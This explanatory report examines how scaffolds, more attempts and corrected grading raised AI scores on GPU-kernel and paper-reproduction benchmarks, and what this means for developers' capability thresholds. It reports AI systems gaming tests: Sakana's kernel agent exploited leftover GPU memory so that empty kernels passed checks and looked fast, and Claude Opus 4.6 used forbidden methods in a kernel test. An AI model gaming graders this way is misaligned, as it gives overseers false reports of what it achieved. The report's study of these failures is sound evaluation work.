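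The last row of the table comes from the same paper. DeepSeek-R1 had ten turns at each task, and after each one it saw its previous kernel, any error messages and a breakdown of the kernel's running time. Its success rate rose from about a fifth of all tasks to about half. A human programmer normally has this feedback, so the figure of under 20% reflects the test's unusual restrictions as much as the models' ability. The abstract leads with that figure, though it also mentions that feedback improves results.

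Extra attempts without feedback also helped. DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch in 4% of Level 2 tasks with one attempt and in 37% when the researchers kept the best of 100. But in a group of 34 convolution tasks, it wrote no correct kernels in 100 attempts. When the researchers added examples of expert techniques to the prompt, the models tried more ambitious code, made more errors and scored lower overall.

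### METR's re-evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, re-evaluated the models in February 2025. It first removed 45 of the test's 250 tasks because a program could pass them without doing the work, or because the check on its answers was weak. Some of these tasks asked for the average of a set of numbers that always add up to one, so the answer never changes and a program can return a constant instead of calculating it. In others, every output was between −0.01 and 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would fall within the permitted error.

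METR then added 14 harder tasks based on more recent systems, including the language model DeepSeek-V3 and video generators, for a total of 219. It ran all the tasks on an H100 and replaced KernelBench's timer with a more reliable one. It also excluded 18 solutions whose speed it could not measure or did not believe.

The larger change was a scaffold named KernelAgent, which gives the model documentation for two GPU programming languages, CUDA and Triton, and runs eight attempts at a problem in parallel. Whenever an attempt finishes, KernelAgent picks either the original program or one of the attempts so far, taking their speed into account, and the model tries to improve it. This continues for 300 attempts, or 40 for o1, which cost eight times as much to run. As with AIDE in the Kaggle competitions, the model can't stop early, and a good idea from one attempt can carry over to later ones.

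METR puts the cost at up to $35 per agent, compared with around $1 in the original tests, and the whole project took about four weeks of one engineer's time. The fastest kernel that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 wrote with KernelAgent for each task gave an average speedup of 1.81x. The original kernels, which were written without KernelAgent and which METR rescored on its own set of tasks, averaged 1.05x. The lower figure uses the best kernels from all seven models in the original paper, including these three, so the comparison slightly favours the old results.

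Individual agents sped up between 69% and 95% of the problems by at least 2%. METR chose 2% because smaller differences might be noise. The original success rates used a different set of tasks and required only that the new kernel be faster, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But the change is too large for those differences to explain much of it.

### Why METR calls this 15 times higher

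A speedup of 1x means no improvement, so METR compares the gains above 1x. The original kernels gained 0.05 and KernelAgent's gained 0.81, about 16 times as much. METR's figure of 15 presumably comes from unrounded numbers.

The comparison is fair but easy to misread. The new kernels run 1.81 / 1.05 = 1.7 times as fast as the old ones, not 15 times as fast. If a job takes 100 hours in PyTorch, a 1.05x speedup cuts it to 95 hours and a 1.81x speedup cuts it to 55, so the time saved rises from 5 hours to 45, or about nine times as much. All three numbers describe the same result, but the hours saved are probably the most useful to someone who pays for computing by the hour.

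The average is a geometric mean. For n tasks with speedups s₁ to sₙ, METR calculates

average speedup = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n),

where each s is the speedup of the best kernel for that task, or 1 if no attempt beat the original code. Suppose an agent makes one program eight times as fast, writes a kernel for a second program that runs at half the original speed, and fails completely on a third. The speedups count as 8, 1 and 1, and the average is the cube root of 8, which is 2x. An ordinary average would be 3.3x.

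The geometric mean keeps a few very large speedups from dominating the average. METR's agents made one program 30 times as fast, but among 219 tasks this result raises the average by only 1.6%. Scores have a floor of 1x because a sensible user would keep the old code if the new code were worse. An agent that never wrote a working kernel would therefore still score 1.00x, so the original 1.05x was very close to the lowest possible score. PyTorch's built-in compiler, which speeds up programs without any language model, did better than 1.05x.

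### What newer models and fine-tuning added

METR also tested o3-mini, which OpenAI had just released. On its own it reached 1.81x, the same as the three older models together, and the best kernels from all the models averaged 2.01x. The newer model raised the combined result by 0.20, while the change of method had raised it by 0.76. METR wrote that speedups had doubled in six months. That increase reflects both better models and better testing, and the testing mattered more over this short period.

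The scores were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, so more attempts would probably have raised them further. METR called its results a likely underestimate for that reason, and because it had spent little on engineering.

METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 1,200 of the best kernels that all the agents had written for Levels 1 to 3, and then tested it on the 14 new tasks. This closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. Fourteen tasks are very few, as METR points out, and results on the ones drawn from DeepSeek-V3 stayed much lower than on the rest. Some of the training kernels also came from stronger, later models, so nobody testing GPT-4o at its launch in 2024 could have had them. This experiment is not included in the 1.81x, but it suggests that a developer who relies on prompts alone may miss a good deal of what a model could do with modest extra training.

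### What the speedups leave out

METR said that its results did not show that AI agents could automate kernel engineering. The starting programs were simple PyTorch code that a small research group might write, and large developers have already optimised the code they use most. An 81% gain over the starting programs could therefore be no improvement on an expert's version.

No human attempted the same tasks, so it's also unclear how well an engineer with the same budget would have done. The programs ran on one GPU, whereas large developers use thousands and must also speed up the communication between them. The programs ran models but did not train them, and their inputs always had the same dimensions. The permitted error of 0.01 allows less precise arithmetic, which is faster but would be too imprecise for some real uses.

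The best evidence of a real limit is that METR's agents failed when prompted to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel, to new constraints. The agents' own kernels were never as novel or sophisticated as the best that experts had published. METR attributed this partly to KernelAgent, because the models could only write so much text at once and the scaffold had no good way to divide a long program into parts. It thought a similar agent was unlikely ever to write such kernels. Experts also had much larger budgets. METR estimated that leading developers spend around five engineer-years optimising each new model design.

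However, the gains were already worthwhile for small users. METR calculated that optimising a program with o3-mini pays for itself once the program has run for an average of 27 hours on an H100. A human kernel engineer may charge thousands of dollars for one kernel, which is worthwhile only for programs that run far longer.

Later work reduced the concern that the speedups came from weak starting code. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for matrix multiplication, the operation that NVIDIA has optimised most heavily. Across 1,000 matrix sizes on an A100, its kernels were on average 11.4% faster than NVIDIA's own library with automatic tuning on, and 22% faster than PyTorch, a weaker baseline. The researchers had trained the underlying model extensively on GPU code and then on this one operation, so the result tells us little about what an unmodified model from early 2025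 could have done. It shows, however, that language models can beat expert kernels, at least after specialised training.

### Claude Opus 4.6 with an experimental scaffold

No developer had based a launch-time finding on KernelBench, an academic benchmark. But Anthropic included its own kernel test among the tasks it used to rule out automated AI research, and in February 2026 it published one model's results on that test in two scaffolds.

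The test measures how many times faster the model can make a piece of code. Anthropic estimates that a 4x speedup takes an expert about one hour, 200x about eight hours and 300x about 40 hours. These speedups are much larger than METR's because they come from one program with a lot of room for improvement, and because they are the best of many attempts rather than an average over tasks.

| Model and scaffold | Best speedup | Comparable expert work, on Anthropic's scale |
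|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | 190x | Just under 8 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard scaffold | 222.5x | Over 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | 427x | Over 40 hours |

The experimental scaffold made Opus 4.6's best result 2.2 times as high. On Anthropic's scale, that moved the model from about a day of expert work to more than a week. A developer that set its rule-out mark at 300x would have found the model well below the mark if it used only the standard scaffold, but clearly above it with the experimental one.

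Anthropic took this as a sign of "some capability overhang", meaning that the model's current tools were limiting what it could do. It described its argument that the model had not crossed the threshold as weaker than for any previous model, and called the situation a grey zone. It expected that near-future models would probably cross the threshold.

This reading is reasonable for the kernel task, but one task is limited evidence that it holds more widely. Anthropic did not describe the experimental scaffold alongside the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the scaffold was a general improvement or suited only to this kind of problem. A best result also depends on luck and the number of attempts. Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic considers generally weaker, beat Opus 4.6's best result in the standard scaffold less than two weeks later. Opus 4.6 also used forbidden methods in two parts of a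 kernel test, though Anthropic did not think such problems changed its overall picture of the model.

Neither result affected Anthropic's formal conclusion. The rule-out mark for this task was 100x, and Opus 4.6's average was above it even in the standard scaffold, so the test could no longer help rule out the capability. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey, which asked respondents to allow for three more months of work on scaffolds and tools, and so in effect to estimate g, the gain still available from better elicitation.

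At first, five of the 16 said that the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher by then, or already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, which brought the count to zero. Anthropic had good reason to check, because some of the five had given other answers that were inconsistent with a yes. But it followed up only with the people who had said yes, which tends to shift a survey's result towards no. The staff's main complaints were that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with unclear goals and to weigh the organisation's priorities, and a scaffold that produces faster kernels would not necessarily help with either.

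### AlphaEvolve and Google's own kernels

Google DeepMind applied the same approach to code its experts had already optimised. AlphaEvolve, a scaffold it announced in May 2025, improves programs by a process modelled on evolution. It used two existing models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the system then repeats a cycle:

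1. It takes a program from its database, along with some other good ones for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. One of the models proposes changes. Flash is faster and supplies most of the ideas, while Pro supplies occasional better ones.
3. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with small tests so that it wastes little time on bad ideas.
4. The program goes into the database with its score, and may become the starting point for a later cycle.

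The database keeps a variety of programs, not only the fastest, because a slow program may contain an idea that proves useful later. KernelAgent did something similar on a smaller scale. A predecessor of AlphaEvolve needed millions of attempts from small models, but Novikov and colleagues found that thousands were enough with stronger ones.

The most important kernel result was a rule that AlphaEvolve found for tiling. To multiply large matrices, a program cuts them into blocks that fit into fast memory, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip and the size of the matrices. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule made an important kernel in Gemini's architecture 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that the 23% is an average speedup over rules designed by human experts. AlphaEvolve also made a version of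 FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler.

These gains are small compared with METR's 81%, but they are arguably more impressive, because Google was already running expert code at enormous scale and had every reason to make it fast. They also weaken one of METR's conclusions. Three months earlier, METR's agents had been unable to adapt FlashAttention 2, but a more elaborate scaffold with models of the same generation improved a FlashAttention kernel. The tasks were different, though, and speeding up an existing kernel is easier than redesigning it for new constraints.

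AlphaEvolve's results do not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold, because Google DeepMind compared the new kernel with its engineers' work and not with what Gemini would have written in a single attempt. The results are therefore weaker evidence of under-elicitation than METR's, although someone testing Gemini 2.0 with one prompt per task would probably not have predicted them.

Making the kernel 23% faster shortened the whole training run by only 1% because the kernel took up a small part of the run. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so to save 1% of the run, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%. A developer could combine many such improvements, but this one is far from the substantially faster progress that defines Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold.

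The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported a similar saving. Its search, which also learns from running its code, cut development from weeks to hours and produced speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on the company's production workloads. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the system had become a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. It had also taken only two days to find better rules for managing a chip's short-term memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

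All of these systems need a program to score each attempt automatically. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. Kernels suit the method almost perfectly, so the gains on them are probably close to the most that extra attempts and a better scaffold can add to a model's results.

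## Did scores for reproducing research papers rise in the same way?

Reproducing a published paper is closer to ordinary research than entering Kaggle competitions or writing GPU kernels, because the agent must work out what to build and can't see how its work will be graded. PaperBench gives an agent the text of a machine learning paper and asks it to write all the code and run the experiments. CORE-Bench supplies the researchers' code and data, and the agent has to get the code running and report the results. Scores on both rose when people changed the scaffold, but about a third of the best-known increase on CORE-Bench came from corrected grading.

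### How PaperBench grades a reproduction

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 and later used it as one of the six tests behind its finding for GPT-5. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted in 2024, on subjects from reinforcement learning to language models. They estimate that a human expert would need at least several days to replicate one.

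The agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and a computer with one GPU. It is not allowed to look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden websites and set the scores of 10 of their 646 runs to zero. The agent submits its code with a script that reruns everything, and a fresh computer runs the script before grading. This makes it harder for an agent to pass off copied numbers as its own results.

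Each paper has a grading rubric that one of its authors helped to write. The rubric divides the replication into parts, and those into smaller parts, until each item is simple enough to pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these items, of three types:

- 3,674 items on code development ask whether the code appears to do what the paper describes. One checks that a program sorts its reward signal into 32 bins.
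- 4,076 items on execution ask whether the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- 566 items on matching results ask whether the outcome agrees with the paper's.

Every part has a weight for its importance. If a section of the rubric has n parts with scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its own score is

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Repeating the same calculation up to the top of the rubric gives the paper's replication score. The main result is the average of these scores over the 20 papers, so a paper with 1,963 items counts as much as one with 69.

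Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model, o3-mini, does it for about $66. Starace and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random guessing. It scored 0.83 overall, with its highest score on checking results (0.94) and its lowest on judging code (0.72). The lower code score matters for the later comparisons because most of them use only the code items.

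### What happened when o1 could not stop early

Starace and colleagues first used a simple scaffold, BasicAgent, which lets the model use its tools until it decides to stop or 12 hours have passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less.

Every model except Claude often stopped early, saying either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

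The paper's abstract gives Claude's 21.0% as the best result, although o1's 24.4% appears a few pages later. Starace and colleagues did not believe their scores were the upper limit for these models. They thought the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and suspected that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop without also changing the prompts. Because they made both changes at once, their results can't show how much each contributed.

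Scores for the separate types of item show what o1 did with the extra time:

| Type of item | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | o1, BasicAgent | o1, IterativeAgent | Best human attempts, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 35.4% | 19.5% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Matching results | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.9% |

All of o1's improvement came from writing more of the code. It ran no more of the experiments than before and still matched none of the papers' results. The scripts agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is very short for a set of machine learning experiments. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its overall score only to 26.0%.

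### The human baseline

Eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning tried to reproduce four of the papers, with three people working on each. They worked part-time over four weeks, mostly with the same type of GPU as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After one week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

On the three papers that humans worked on for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison favours the humans because it uses the best of their three attempts but o1's average. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, while the humans started slowly and overtook it after about 24 hours.

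Even the best humans matched less than a tenth of the results, by weight. A skilled person therefore scores well below 100% after a week of full-time work, and an agent that scored 45% would have done better than these experts on the same papers.

### Better scaffolds for writing the code

Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on all 20 PaperBench papers costs $8,000, plus the cost of grading. They also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the reproduction step and grades only the 3,674 code items. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. Most developers of later scaffolds have used Code-Dev.

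*Paper2Code*, first released in April 2025, introduced PaperCoder, which makes the model plan the whole project, then analyse what each file must do, and then write the files, starting with the ones that others depend on. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.1% on the code-only version with PaperCoder, compared with 35.4% in BasicAgent, and that o3-mini scored 45.1% with PaperCoder, compared with 16.4% in IterativeAgent.

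The older scores come from the code items in OpenAI's full test, where the agents also had to run experiments. The extra work probably makes little difference, because o1 scored 43.3% on the code items in the full test and 43.4% when it only had to write code.

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its scaffold condenses the paper to be reproduced into a detailed plan, then writes one file at a time, giving the model short summaries of the files already written instead of their full text. It then runs the code and fixes errors. On five papers, DeepCode averaged 85.4%. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 58.4% in Cursor, a commercial code editor.

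| Model | Test | Lower result | Higher result | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Full, 20 papers | BasicAgent: 13.2% | IterativeAgent: 24.4% | 11.2 |
| o3-mini | Full, 20 papers | BasicAgent: 2.6% | IterativeAgent: 8.5% | 5.9 |
| o3-mini | Code only, 20 papers | IterativeAgent: 16.4% | PaperCoder: 45.1% | 28.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code only, 20 papers | BasicAgent: 35.4% | PaperCoder: 51.1% | 15.7 |
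| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code only, 5 papers | Claude Code: 58.7% | DeepCode: 85.4% | 26.7 |

DeepCode's gain over Claude Code varied between papers. On a paper about statistical inference, DeepCode scored 85% and Claude Code 38%, but on one about how training makes language models less toxic, the difference was only 7 points. Li and colleagues also ran the competing tools themselves. Claude Code is a general product that nobody had adapted to this task, so the comparison shows the value of specialised software more than a fault in Claude Code.

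The choice of model affected scores about as much as the choice between DeepCode and Claude Code. When Li and colleagues ran DeepCode with different models on three papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 48% and 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 72% and 82%, a difference of about 25 points.

It's less clear how far these gains carry over to the full benchmark. In o1's results, papers with a code-only score one point higher had a full score only about 0.45 points higher on average, and the correlation was weak, at 0.48. At that rate, PaperCoder's 28.7-point gain with o3-mini would correspond to about 13 points on the full test. *Paper2Code* reports a test on ten papers with the full rubric, in which PaperCoder scored 28.5% and IterativeAgent 11.2%. The 17-point difference is roughly in line with that estimate, but a language model had debugged PaperCoder's programs when they failed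 to run.

Two later projects have compared scaffolds on the full benchmark while keeping the models the same. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents a scaffold called AiScientist and reports gains over the better of OpenAI's two original scaffolds, using Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5. *CLEAR* (2026) presents another scaffold and compares it with AiScientist and both of OpenAI's scaffolds, using the same two models. OpenAI's launch findings did not cover either model, so these results are only indirect evidence about those findings.

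### Comparisons that mix models and versions

Some larger claims about PaperBench compare scores that measure different things. Li and colleagues emphasise DeepCode's average of 73.5% on all 20 papers, which they call a 70% improvement on the best earlier general-purpose agent. That agent, o1, scored 43.3%. DeepCode was running Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about nine months after o1, so the 70% gain reflects both a better scaffold and a better model.

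DeepCode is also reported to have beaten human experts on three papers, scoring 75.9% against their 72.4%. The human score covers only the code items. The same people scored 41.4% on the full rubric, and they spent part of their time running experiments, which DeepCode's score did not require. The 3.5-point lead is also smaller than the 4.5-point margin of error on DeepCode's score. The results suggest that DeepCode wrote code about as complete as the best human attempts, but the automated judge that scored it is weakest at grading code.

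The mix-up is harder to spot in *ReproAgent* (2026). A table of code-only scores lists 19.8% for BasicAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.7% for the new scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of 53.9 points. But the BasicAgent scores for individual papers match OpenAI's results on the full benchmark, where the model lost marks for experiments it never ran. The older model's code-only score with BasicAgent was 35.4%, which reduces the gain to 38.3 points, and some of that gain comes from the newer model.

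As with the Kaggle competitions, newer models may also have learned solutions in training, because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online. Comparing one model's results under two scaffolds largely avoids this problem, because the model's training is the same in both cases.

Code-only scores have since levelled off. DeepCode reached 73.5% in December 2025, and in August 2026 ReproAgent reported 73.7% and *DeepRepro* (2026) 75.1%. The scaffolds may be reaching the limit of what better planning can add, or the grading may be lowering the scores. CORE-Bench shows how large the effect of grading can be.

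### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench, which a team at Princeton University released in 2024, tests whether an agent can rerun published research. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code, data and basic instructions. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a model or the label of a line in a graph. The 45 tasks come from computer science, social science and medicine.

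The team tests many models on its website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It built a scaffold called CORE-Agent for this benchmark and used it with every model so that differences in score would reflect the models. In late November 2025, the team reported that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%, below the 51% of the older Claude Opus 4.1.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got 78%. He also found tasks that the grading program had marked wrongly. The Princeton team spent three days checking his results and published its account on December 3 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team accepted the model's answers in eight tasks and removed a ninth, which nobody could complete because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

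| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks passed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 | – |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 | 35.6 |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 | 17.7 |

The scaffold therefore added about 36 points, two-thirds of the increase, and the corrected grading added about 17 (18 before rounding). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same episode but leads with the grading errors and mentions the "less constrained scaffold" only briefly, so a reader could easily conclude that faulty grading was the main cause.

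According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the higher-scoring run, in Claude Code, cost $87, while the run in CORE-Agent cost $169, both before any discount for reused text. METR's gains on GPU kernels, by contrast, came with a budget many times larger than the original.

The split between scaffold and grading is uncertain because the team corrected the grades only for the Claude Code run, and CORE-Agent may also have given right answers that the program rejected. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later tested Opus 4.5 on a corrected set of 39 tasks (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). It scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks, down from 16.

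Many of the tasks in that later test were different, CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes, and only the Claude Code run used the model's extended reasoning. Still, the result suggests that the 36 points depended partly on the faulty tasks and on the settings of the first test.

### The same change with other models

Carlini also ran three older Claude models in Claude Code, with mixed results:

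| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

All these scores use the original grading. Each comes from a single run, and one task is worth 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of about 10 points. Opus 4.1's lower score and Sonnet 4's higher score in Claude Code may both be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Opus 4.5 result. The leaderboard lists CORE-Agent's scores for the two Sonnet models under a high reasoning setting but gives no setting for Claude Code, so the scaffold may not be the only difference.

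The Princeton team was unsure why the effect varied so much and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have trained the 4.5 models to work especially well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either would explain why the two newest models gained the most. The four results can't distinguish between the hypotheses, although later controlled tests have shown that the best scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another.

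The team had assumed that one scaffold would be fair to every model, but now doubted this. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor, so the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold. The team concluded that AI companies should name the scaffold whenever they publish a score. OpenAI didn't name the one it used for GPT-5's Kaggle result, which is one reason outsiders can't explain that result.

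### Why the grading errors appeared so late

When the Princeton team built CORE-Bench, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. For n runs with standard deviation s, the range is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t is about 4.3 for three runs. If the runs gave 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the grading program would accept anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But some programs give exactly the same answer every time. Then s is zero, the range shrinks to a single number, and the program rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. In an example from Anthropic, it expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

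Other tasks had unclear questions, and the program rejected reasonable interpretations. Opus 4.5 also solved some tasks by correct methods that the team had not foreseen.

When the benchmark was new, the best agents passed about 20% of the tasks. Most failures came before the agent reached an answer, for instance while it was installing software, so those runs couldn't show whether the grading program would reject correct answers. The team found that automatic grading worked well up to a score of about 80%, after which people had to check the remaining failures by hand.

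A simple calculation shows why the problem grows with ability. Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the tasks, and the grading wrongly fails a share e of its correct solutions. Its measured score is

p × (1 − e),

which is too low by p × e. If e is 20%, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks scores 16%, and few people would notice the missing 4 points. An agent that solves 95% scores 76%, close to the 78% that Opus 4.5 received. A developer who used this test to rule out a dangerous ability, with a mark of 80%, would have recorded a failure for a model that deserved to pass.

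Anthropic reports a similar error in some of METR's tasks, where the model was instructed to reach a certain score but graded on whether it exceeded that score. Models that followed the instructions got lower marks than models that ignored them. When a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic now treats the task as probably faulty, and its staff read the records of failed attempts before they trust a score.

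Closer checks of CORE-Bench also found errors that favoured the agents. Nadgir and colleagues identified 15 tasks with faults such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 in which an agent could find or guess the answer without rerunning the research. In one of these 20, the agent could guess a line's label from its colour, because a popular graphics program always uses colours in the same order. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the original 45 needed to be changed or removed. The 95% from December 2025 may therefore include some tasks that Opus 4.5 passed without rerunning the research. Its 89.7% on the corrected tasks is probably the better estimate.

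PaperBench could have a similar problem. Its code-only scores have stalled at around 75%, near the best human score, and its judge's grades for code often differ from experts' grades. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the papers' original code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy. Experts could check the items that the best agents fail, as the Princeton team did, to see how much of the missing 25% comes from agents' errors.

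### What "solved" means for CORE-Bench

The Princeton team declared the benchmark solved but listed several ways in which real work is harder. It had chosen only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes and checked that each one could be reproduced. The questions cover only a few results from each paper. The benchmark also tests a narrow part of AI research. Only 18 of the 45 tasks come from computer science, and in every task someone else has already had the idea, designed the experiment and written the code.

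The high scores extend to unfamiliar subjects. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and GPT-5.2 passed all of them in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Five of the researchers then tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science, without first checking that the results could be reproduced. Each did half of their papers alone and half with GPT-5.4, in random order.

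Participants took 2.1 times as long without AI as with it. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work once a person had started the agent. The true difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with AI did. However, the participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had help, which may have affected how they worked. With or without AI, they failed to match the published result for two of the ten machine learning papers.

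## When did a higher result fail to hold up, or more effort find little?

On February 20, 2025, six days after METR published its kernel results, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced far larger speedups on the same benchmark, but some of them were false. A re-evaluation can give wrong results, just as a launch test can, and even a sound one may take a lot of effort and find little.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

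Like KernelAgent, the AI CUDA Engineer is a scaffold that translates PyTorch programs into CUDA and then searches for faster versions. In each round, a mix of models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposes four new ones. Sakana said the system could make common operations run 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381x on single tasks.

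The typical gain was much smaller, with a median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench tasks. The median of 1.52x in Lange and colleagues' abstract covers only the 186 tasks in which the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's.

Sakana also published the kernels. Users of the social network X soon ran them, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that Sakana's code contained a subtle mistake, and noted that two of its benchmark runs disagreed. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked a reader, main_horse, for testing the kernels and showing that the system had found a way to cheat.

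The system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the check on their answers. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which built KernelBench, has described how such an exploit works. The grading program runs the original PyTorch code, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from the same place. A kernel that does nothing will pass because the correct answer is already there, and it will also look extremely fast.

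Before the announcement, Sakana had thrown out some early results because its system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). These first checks evidently missed other exploits. The company apologised, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the true improvement would be closer to 10% to 100% (a speedup of 1.1x to 2x).

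Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. Their updated system averaged a 3.13x speedup on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. When they excluded the 88 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49x, a loss of more than three-quarters of the gain above 1x.

They gave two examples of what they call fake speedups. One task includes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the result is always 1, and a kernel that just wrote in the 1 ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The other task multiplies by a diagonal matrix, and a kernel that only rescaled the rows ran 51 times as fast as the full multiplication in the starting program. These two results alone would add almost 0.9 to an ordinary average speedup over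 200 tasks.

"Fake" is a harsh word for the second example, since that kernel gives the right answer for any diagonal matrix and would help someone with wasteful code. But a programmer could get most of the same saving by changing a line of PyTorch, so the 51x speedup is weak evidence of skill with GPUs. Some real improvement remained after the correction. The 1.49x is a strict estimate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had judged the starting program inefficient for most of the tasks that Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded. It also comes from newer models than the February results, so it doesn't measure exactly what the original system could do.

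### How small tasks distort a speedup

METR had already removed many flawed tasks from KernelBench. The benchmark's creators later repaired most of the flaws and fixed a further problem that Tri Dao, who developed FlashAttention, had pointed out. On an H100, dozens of Level 1 and 2 tasks finished in microseconds.

Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, however little work it does. Suppose a program has three operations that each take 5 microseconds to start and 1 microsecond to calculate, for a total of 18. A fused kernel that does all three starts only once and takes 5 + 3 = 8 microseconds. It is 2.25 times as fast, although the calculation is no faster. With 1,000 times as much data, the two versions would take 3,015 and 3,005 microseconds, and the gain would be 0.3%.

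Starting time can also make a real improvement look small. If a kernel takes 5 microseconds to start and 1 to calculate, doubling the speed of the calculation cuts the total only from 6 microseconds to 5.5.

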